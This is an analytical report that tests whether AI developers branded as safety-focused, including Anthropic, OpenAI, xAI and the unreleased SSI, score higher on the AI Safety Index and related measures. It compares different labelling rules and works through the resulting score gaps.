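SSI looked less like a small research group after July 27, 2026, when it announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that would increase its computing power about tenfold. NVIDIA (2026) said it had invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, and Sutskever said the research was worth scaling up. Neither company disclosed the sum, but Globes put it at about $5 billion. That would bring the total from SSI's three rounds to about $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of more than $7 billion.

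Nvidia's engineers have presumably seen more of SSI's work than anyone else outside the company, so their interest is some evidence that the research is real. But Nvidia sells the chips SSI will use, and FutureSearch rightly points out that praise from an investor and supplier isn't an independent assessment of a model.

Rumours of a first release followed within weeks. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to launch a model in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just got access to a new model, which he didn't name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, connected his post to SSI, partly because his firm is an investor. Globes also reported that a Toronto researcher had tried a model from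 an unnamed, secretive company and was amazed by how much it knew about him.

By these accounts, the model could update its own weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, while it read a document. Today's models mostly stop learning when their training ends. Experts cited by Globes thought SSI's version should also be safer, because earlier attempts at continuous learning had made models forget their safety training. If the rumour was true, though, the model would be hard to assess, because evaluators test a model before its release and this one could change afterwards.

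No launch came in August, or after more rumours in October. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026) found no model, paper or public demonstration by 26 November, and only funding, leadership changes and computing deals on the company's updates page. Of the people behind the August reports, only Baker had named SSI, and both he and Casado stood to gain financially from the excitement.

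In August, FutureSearch put the chance of SSI releasing or announcing anything in 2026 at 38 per cent. By late November it had cut that to 3 per cent, according to its *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The same forecast gives a 40 per cent chance that SSI shows the public nothing before the end of 2028. If SSI does show something, a research paper or a demonstration is the most likely form.

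### Whether SSI belongs in a frontier sample

Because SSI has no measured performance, on a strict definition it isn't a frontier developer at all.

If researchers admit only companies that have released a model, they exclude any company that has chosen not to release one out of caution. The companies left in the safety-branded group may well be the less cautious ones.

Outsiders can't tell from SSI's silence whether the company is wisely holding back a dangerous model or its ideas haven't worked. Sutskever told Patel that he was investigating promising ideas to see whether they were correct, which fits either possibility.

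Including SSI also makes the safety-branded group's average conduct score too uncertain to be useful. If the group were Anthropic and SSI, and Anthropic had a hypothetical score of 70 out of 100, the average could be anywhere from 35 to 85, because SSI's score is unknown. An assessor who graded SSI on published evidence alone would probably put it near the bottom, because it has published no safety framework or test results. That would be reasonable for a company selling a chatbot to millions of people, but it seems harsh for one with no users.

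SSI should therefore stay out of any calculation of the gap but keep its row in the table of criteria. This exclusion could last a long time, because FutureSearch expects SSI to reach the frontier around June 2030, possibly without showing the public anything. If so, SSI would be a frontier developer that nobody outside the company could grade.

A researcher who labels SSI now can be sure that its later conduct didn't influence the label. Anyone labeling Anthropic or OpenAI already knows a good deal about how those companies have behaved, but SSI hasn't yet done much that an outsider could score. If it does release a model, it will offer a cleaner test than its rivals can of whether a safety brand predicts a company's conduct.

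### Anthropic as the reference case

People who argue about the label usually accept it for Anthropic and dispute it for the other companies. Anthropic passes the any-one and three-of-five rules at both dates, so it looks like a safe reference case.

The best argument against giving Anthropic the label is that the coding has been lenient. Its legal purpose, if judged alone, earns only "partly" for promising to develop AI "responsibly". The entry for its founders' motive also drops to "partly" if only their first-year statements count, because those give thin evidence of a concern for safety. Legal form and staff are already coded "partly", so messaging would be the only "yes" and Anthropic would score 3, the same as OpenAI's current score. Anthropic would then fail the three-of-five rule, leaving SSI as the only company with the label. Since SSI has no conduct score, there would be no gap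 to calculate.

The argument is sound, but a coder who is strict with Anthropic has to be equally strict with the other companies. If only OpenAI's current mission sentence counts, its rating for documents drops to "no". If the Foundation's stake counts as a financial interest, OpenAI's rating for legal form drops to "partly". Together, these changes lower OpenAI's score to 2. Anthropic still scores higher than every company except possibly SSI, and it keeps its "yes" for messaging, the hardest entry to dispute.

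Critics more often point to Anthropic's conduct, such as its abandoned promise to pause or how fast it builds new models. Those are reasons to give it a low conduct score, but they don't affect whether it counts as safety-branded.

One version of the criticism does bear on whether a company counts as safety-branded. It holds that people who believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and build it anyway, can't claim to be preventing one. The usual defence is that someone else would build it first and take less care. Whether or not that defence succeeds, the criticism applies to every developer whose founders have warned about AI, so a coder who accepted it would not label any company safety-branded.

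A harder problem is that the criteria may be modelled on Anthropic. They include a safety-first slogan, benefit status and a board partly chosen by outsiders, all of which Anthropic has. Anyone who listed the signs of a safety-minded company with Anthropic in mind would inevitably find them there. Whoever chose these five criteria knew they would favour Anthropic, although the fit isn't perfect, since a keyword search of founding certificates misses the company and its Trust has never visibly overruled management.

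Any current finding about safety-branded companies is mostly a finding about Anthropic. Without Anthropic, the any-one rule leaves OpenAI as the only labelled company with a conduct score, and the three-of-five rule leaves none.

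## How the choice of rule changes the comparison

The AI Safety Index covers every company on the candidate list except SSI. A researcher can therefore apply different rules for the safety-branded label to the same conduct scores and see how much the gap between labeled and unlabeled companies changes.

### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. Each indicator covers one practice, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two, one on companies' responses to serious incidents and one on their military work.

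The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and sent it to seven outside experts on AI and its governance. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well, on the American scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3). The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then took an equally weighted average of the six domain scores, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

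| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
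| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

A high score here means only that a company did better than its rivals. The existential safety domain covers companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, and the best grade in it is a D+. The scores also predate the pause in releases that Anthropic announced in November.

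### One gap worked in full

Suppose a coder labels companies that are benefit corporations today, which gives the label to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their mean is:

(2.66 + 2.28) ÷ 2 = 2.47

The other seven companies' scores add up to 6.53, so their mean is:

6.53 ÷ 7 = 0.93

The labelled companies average 2.47 and the others 0.93, a gap of 1.54 points. On the institute's scale, those averages are a C+ and a D-.

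The coder might compare only American companies, since they work under similar laws. That leaves Google DeepMind (counted as American because Google owns it), Meta and xAI in the comparison group, with a mean of 3.98 ÷ 3, or 1.33. The labelled mean stays at 2.47, so the gap falls to 1.14.

### Eight groupings

If Anthropic always counts as safety-branded, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each may or may not, there are eight possible groupings. The table shows the gap for each, with exact halves rounded up. It leaves out SSI because SSI has no score.

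| Labelled companies | A rule that gives this grouping | Gap, all nine | Gap, five American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety is the main claim on the company's own pages | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Benefit corporation status in December 2026 | 1.54 | 1.14 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | None of the five criteria | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Anthropic, xAI | Benefit corporation status on 1 January 2024 | 0.49 | −0.21 |
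| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Best-known founder signed the 2023 extinction statement | 1.56 | 1.33 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | Founders gave AI's dangers as a reason for starting the company, with xAI's borderline case accepted | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | None of the five criteria | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Founders warned that AI could cause a catastrophe | 1.13 | 0.58 |

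Several rules can produce the same grouping. The current three-of-five rule also leaves Anthropic as the only labelled company with a score, while the any-one rule leaves two, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Across all nine companies, the labelled group leads under every grouping, by between half a point and one and a half points. Among the American companies alone, it trails under two of the eight groupings. No criterion produces the grouping behind the −0.03 gap, so the only reversal a coder could reach by applying a criterion is the one based on benefit status at the start of 2024.

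Some rules give groupings that aren't in the table. If the label goes to any company with a founder who signed the 2023 pause letter, OpenAI and xAI get it and Anthropic doesn't. The gap is then 0.25 for all nine companies and −0.53 for the American ones. If the label goes to companies that told the institute they had a team for long-term safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta get it, and the gap is 1.22 for all nine companies and 0.76 for the American ones. So including Meta lowers the gap much less than including xAI would, although Meta's inclusion seemed a good reason to reject the second rule.

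### Why xAI's placement matters most

Whether OpenAI still deserves the label is probably the most heated of these disputes, but it hardly affects the result. The gap is 1.56 with Anthropic alone and 1.54 with OpenAI added. Adding xAI instead of OpenAI reduces the gap to 0.49.

A formula shows why. Suppose the labelled group has *n* companies with mean *L*, and the comparison group has *m* companies with mean *C*. Moving a company with score *s* from the comparison group to the labelled group changes the gap by:

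(*s* − *L*) ÷ (*n* + 1) + (*s* − *C*) ÷ (*m* − 1)

The first term is the change in the labelled group's mean, and the second is the effect of removing the company from the comparison group.

When OpenAI joins Anthropic in the labelled group, the first term is (2.28 − 2.66) ÷ 2, or −0.19, because OpenAI lowers that group's average. The second term is (2.28 − 1.10) ÷ 7, or +0.17, because the comparison group loses its highest-scoring member, and the two terms nearly cancel.

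For xAI, both terms are negative. The first is (0.65 − 2.66) ÷ 2, or −1.01, and the second is (0.65 − 1.10) ÷ 7, or −0.06. xAI scores far below Anthropic and somewhat below the comparison group, so moving it into Anthropic's group lowers that group's average and raises the comparison group's.

Including xAI lowers the labelled group's average score less when the group is larger. Adding it to Anthropic alone lowers the average by 1.07 points, but adding it to a group of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lowers it by only 0.44, because three higher scores dilute xAI's. A strict rule that admits xAI is therefore worse for the labelled group than a loose rule that admits every developer.

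Labelling Mistral safety-branded would shrink the gap even more than labelling xAI. If a coder labelled Anthropic and Mistral, the gap would be 0.28. But nobody proposes to call Mistral safety-branded, while a reader who judges by Elon Musk's warnings has a real argument for including xAI. xAI's placement matters most because it has both a low score and a plausible claim to the label.

### How the comparison group can reverse the sign

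Anthropic and xAI, the labelled pair, average 1.655. This is above the 1.17 average for the other seven companies but below the 1.87 average for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alone. The sign of the difference therefore depends on whether the comparison group includes Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which together average 0.64.

There is a good case for leaving them out. The institute says that a fair comparison between Chinese and American companies is difficult because American companies tend to make voluntary promises, while Chinese ones tend to follow government rules and draft standards. It gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation to reduce the problem, but it also writes that Z.ai's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". If that is right, part of the nine-company gap comes from differences in how the two countries regulate AI. Of the nine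 companies, only the five American ones have published a safety framework.

The argument against a broad rule is that it leaves so few American companies for comparison. If a coder labels Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as safety-branded, the comparison group is Meta, and the gap of 0.58 is only the difference between those four companies and Meta. A bad year at Meta would then look like evidence for safety branding.

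A third option is to keep only the five companies that answered the institute's survey, so that no company loses points for not responding. The gap is then 1.04 if only Anthropic counts as safety-branded and 1.07 if OpenAI does too. The two figures are close because this option excludes xAI, which didn't answer the survey and causes most of the instability in the comparison.

The comparison among American developers seems the better of the main two for a claim about brands, because it holds more of the other differences constant. Someone choosing between Claude and a Chinese model would reasonably want the comparison that includes all nine.

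### The same rule in earlier editions

The reversal is also recent. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. On average, Anthropic and xAI scored 0.30 higher than the other three American companies. Their lead fell to 0.09 in the institute's December 2025 scores, and by July 2026 they trailed by 0.21.

The rule and its labels were the same each time because they depend on companies' legal status on 1 January 2024. Between the two July editions, xAI's score fell by 0.58, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each gained between 0.18 and 0.26. The two groups would have tied in 2026 if xAI had scored 1.08, less than it scored the year before.

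xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey, so some of its fall may reflect missing information. The newest edition also has two extra indicators and one new reviewer, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable over time.

The gap for Anthropic alone among these five companies was 1.10 in both July 2025 and July 2026, so a researcher who used the strict messaging rule would have reported the same finding twice. A researcher who classified companies by their 2024 benefit-corporation status would have reported opposite findings in the two years, and might have wrongly attributed the change to some event affecting benefit corporations.

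### Bounds for Safe Superintelligence

Several rules count SSI as safety-branded even though nobody has graded it. To see how much the missing grade could affect the comparison, we can give SSI the worst possible score, 0, and then the best, 4.3.

| Labelled companies with SSI | Rule | Gap against all unlabelled companies | Gap against American ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SSI | Three of five, now | 0.23 to 2.38 | −0.23 to 1.92 |
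| Anthropic, OpenAI, SSI | Any one, now | 0.71 to 2.15 | 0.32 to 1.75 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SSI | Extinction statement | 0.98 to 2.06 | 0.75 to 1.83 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, SSI | Founders' motive | 0.42 to 1.49 | −0.27 to 0.81 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, SSI | Founders' warnings | 0.75 to 1.61 | 0.20 to 1.06 |

The width of each range is 4.3 points divided by the number of labelled companies. With two companies, it is 2.15 points, which is wider than any gap in the earlier table. With five, it is 0.86 points.

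SSI is unlikely to score near the top, because no company in the index has reached 2.7 and SSI has published almost nothing for a reviewer to credit. If SSI matched Anthropic's 2.66, the nine-company gap under the current three-of-five rule would be 1.56, the same as for Anthropic alone. The realistic range for the gap is therefore about 0.23 to 1.56, and grading SSI would probably lower the gap.

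SSI would need a score of 0.47, the same as DeepSeek's, for the labelled pair to match the American companies. An assessor who treated SSI's silence as a failure could easily give it a lower score.

### The data without Anthropic

Anthropic is in all eight groupings and has the highest score, so it could account for the whole result. A researcher can check this by removing Anthropic from the data and recalculating each gap.

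| Labelled companies that remain | Gap, other eight | Gap, other four American |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.04 | 0.59 |
| xAI | −0.52 | −1.22 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| OpenAI, xAI | 0.49 | −0.20 |
| Google DeepMind, xAI | 0.31 | −0.47 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | 0.87 | 0.33 |

For the groupings without xAI, the lead depends less on Anthropic's score than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI together led the other companies by 1.54. With Anthropic excluded, OpenAI alone leads the remaining companies by 1.35, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind together lead by 1.39, although the strictest rules wouldn't label either company safety-branded.

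When a grouping includes xAI, its result depends mostly on Anthropic. The rule based on founders' motive gives a small American gap of 0.20 with Anthropic and −0.20 without it. Any positive result from that rule therefore depends on Anthropic's score outweighing xAI's.

### Circularity in the index

Some of the index's indicators overlap with the criteria for counting a developer as safety-branded, so the comparison risks being circular. The overlapping indicators are the ones on legal structure (in the governance domain), leaders' warnings (information sharing) and safety research (existential safety).

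The overlap is most serious in existential safety. Reviewers found that none of the top three companies had an explicit strategy for existential safety, and the institute says these companies outscored the rest only because of their research records and help for outside researchers. If a coder labelled companies as safety-branded by their research output, the labelled companies would lead in that domain almost automatically.

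The overall score is the average of six domain scores, so governance can add at most 4.3 ÷ 6, or 0.72 points, to the gap between labelled companies and the rest. That would require every labelled company to get an A+ in governance and every other company an F. A company whose legal structure raised its governance grade by one full letter would gain 0.17 points overall.

A coder who labels companies by legal form can remove the overlap by dropping the governance domain. The institute doesn't publish numerical scores for each domain, so the coder has to convert the letter grades back into numbers. The letters appear to round down. OpenAI's 2.28, for example, is a C in the scorecard, although the text calls it a C+. Averages calculated from letters are therefore 0.06 to 0.31 lower than the published scores, so the coder has to compare the gap without governance with a gap that is also calculated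 from letters.

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, and average 2.55. Without the 3.0 for governance, the average is 2.46. The other eight companies' average rises from 0.89 to 0.93, because governance was a weak domain for most of them. The gap between Anthropic and the others falls from 1.66 to 1.53.

| Labelled companies | All nine, six domains | All nine, without governance | American, six domains | American, without governance |
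|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1.60 | 1.53 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Anthropic, xAI | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.45 | 1.42 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.23 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

Dropping governance never changes a gap by more than 0.13 or reverses its sign, but it removes more than it needs to. Three of the domain's four indicators concern whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Most people would count publishing one as conduct, and it could account for much of Anthropic's B.

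A stricter test drops existential safety and information sharing as well, leaving risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. On those three, the gap is 1.58 for Anthropic alone, 1.56 for Anthropic and OpenAI, and 0.51 for Anthropic and xAI. Among American companies only, the gap for Anthropic and xAI widens to −0.28. So the indicators that overlap with the label explain very little of the labelled companies' lead.

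Of the six domains, current harms comes closest to measuring results, because it covers benchmark performance, incidents and safeguards rather than what companies say they will do. On that domain, Anthropic alone leads the other eight companies by 1.60. Anthropic and OpenAI together lead the other seven by 1.38, while Anthropic and xAI together lead the other seven by only 0.09. The Chinese companies do better on this domain than on the others, with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud just a step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

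Even with some domains removed, the reviewers still know which companies they are grading. According to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 extinction statement, and a coder might use its list of signatories to assign the safety-branded label. Krueger has nonetheless criticised the companies, calling their lack of credible safety plans "scandalous". Hiding the companies' names wouldn't help much, because an expert would recognise most of the documents.

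### Two other measures

If the pattern comes from the institute's panel, other assessors' scores shouldn't show it. Two sets of such scores from December 2025 cover the same five American companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates 12 company safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16.

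Stelling and colleagues score Meta above Google DeepMind, although Meta is well behind Google DeepMind in the AI Safety Index. They explain that they scored only explicit commitments. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios, while Google DeepMind's uses phrases that leave the company free to decide later.

They also warn that a company may not keep its commitments, citing xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after promising to share its test results.

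These ratings aren't fully independent of the index. The Future of Life Institute took the indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the paper, though its own reviewers did the grading. The ratings are also out of date for Anthropic, because they assess its policy from before February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause.

The second measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers openness. It checked whether 13 companies disclosed 100 kinds of information, including training data, energy use, risk tests and rules for users. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them, a reliability check that the AI Safety Index doesn't report. Anthropic disclosed an average of 52 per cent across 15 topics, Google 40, OpenAI 38, Meta 37 and xAI 17.

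These averages differ a little from the transparency index's headline totals, which count all 100 items equally. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives totals of 31 for Meta and 14 for xAI.

The table gives the gaps among the five American companies on all three measures. The first column is in grade points and the other two are in percentage points, so readers can compare only the signs and the order of the rows across columns.

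| Labelled companies | AI Safety Index | Framework ratings | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.10 | 11.5 | 19.0 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 1.14 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 0.92 | 3.7 | 15.3 |
| Anthropic, xAI | −0.21 | 0.3 | −3.8 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.33 | 10.5 | 16.3 |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | 0.20 | 7.2 | −2.8 |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI | −0.03 | −3.7 | −1.2 |
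| All four | 0.58 | 4.8 | −0.2 |

Every grouping without xAI has a positive gap on all three measures. xAI has the lowest score of the five companies on each, so adding it to any labelled group lowers the gap. On transparency, the gap is negative in all four groupings that include xAI. A researcher who labelled companies by their founders' warnings would find that safety-branded companies lead on the AI Safety Index but are no more open than Meta.

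The effect of the other disputes depends on the measure. Counting OpenAI as safety-branded alongside Anthropic raises the gap in framework ratings by three points, because OpenAI's framework scores almost as well as Anthropic's. It lowers the transparency gap by more than five points and makes little or no difference on the AI Safety Index. Counting Google DeepMind alongside Anthropic instead cuts the framework gap by two-thirds, but has much less effect on the gaps on the other two measures.

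The transparency scores are an imperfect measure of safety. Many of the 100 items, such as a model's water use, have little to do with preventing a catastrophe. Companies that prepared their own reports, as OpenAI, Google and Meta did, also tended to score higher. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) notes that its team compiled Anthropic's report, because Anthropic hadn't sent one, and did the same for xAI. That makes Anthropic's lead more impressive and xAI's low score perhaps a little less damning.

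The results on these measures also depend on which companies are in the comparison group. Against all ten other companies that Stelling and colleagues rated, Anthropic and xAI lead by 7.1 points instead of 0.3, because the added companies include low scorers such as Cohere and Naver. Adding the remaining companies has the opposite effect on transparency, because they include IBM, which averages 93 per cent, and two other very open companies that sell mainly to businesses. The lead for Anthropic alone falls from 19.0 to 10.5, and Anthropic and xAI together now trail by 9.2.

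### A precedent from family firms

Business researchers faced the same problem when they asked whether family firms outperform other companies. The answer depended on whether they counted companies still run by their founders as family firms.

Belén Villalonga and Raphael Amit studied Fortune 500 companies from 1994 to 2000 in *How do family ownership, control and management affect firm value?* (2006). They found that family ownership went with a higher market value when the founder was chief executive, or was chairman with a hired chief executive. When a descendant ran the company, value was lower. An average over all family firms combines these opposite results, so whether family ownership appears to raise or lower value depends partly on how many founders are still in charge.

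In *Are family firms really superior performers?* (2007), Danny Miller and colleagues studied Fortune 1000 companies. They separated firms with a lone founder, where none of the founder's relatives were owners or managers, from firms where several family members were involved. Only the lone-founder firms outperformed. Family firms therefore look better than the rest if the definition counts a lone founder as a family, but the advantage disappears if it requires at least two relatives.

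Like xAI, the lone founders had a debatable claim to the label, but their scores were unusually high rather than low, so studies that gave them the label got a favourable result. These studies had hundreds of companies, whereas the AI comparison has nine. More data would make the estimate of each gap more precise, but researchers would still disagree about which gap to calculate.

Both studies dealt with this by reporting the disputed kinds of firm separately. The same can be done here with almost no extra work. Among the American companies, Anthropic scores 2.66, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.15, Meta scores 1.32 and xAI scores 0.65. Readers can use these four numbers to see how each rule would change the comparison, and that no single average describes both Anthropic and xAI.
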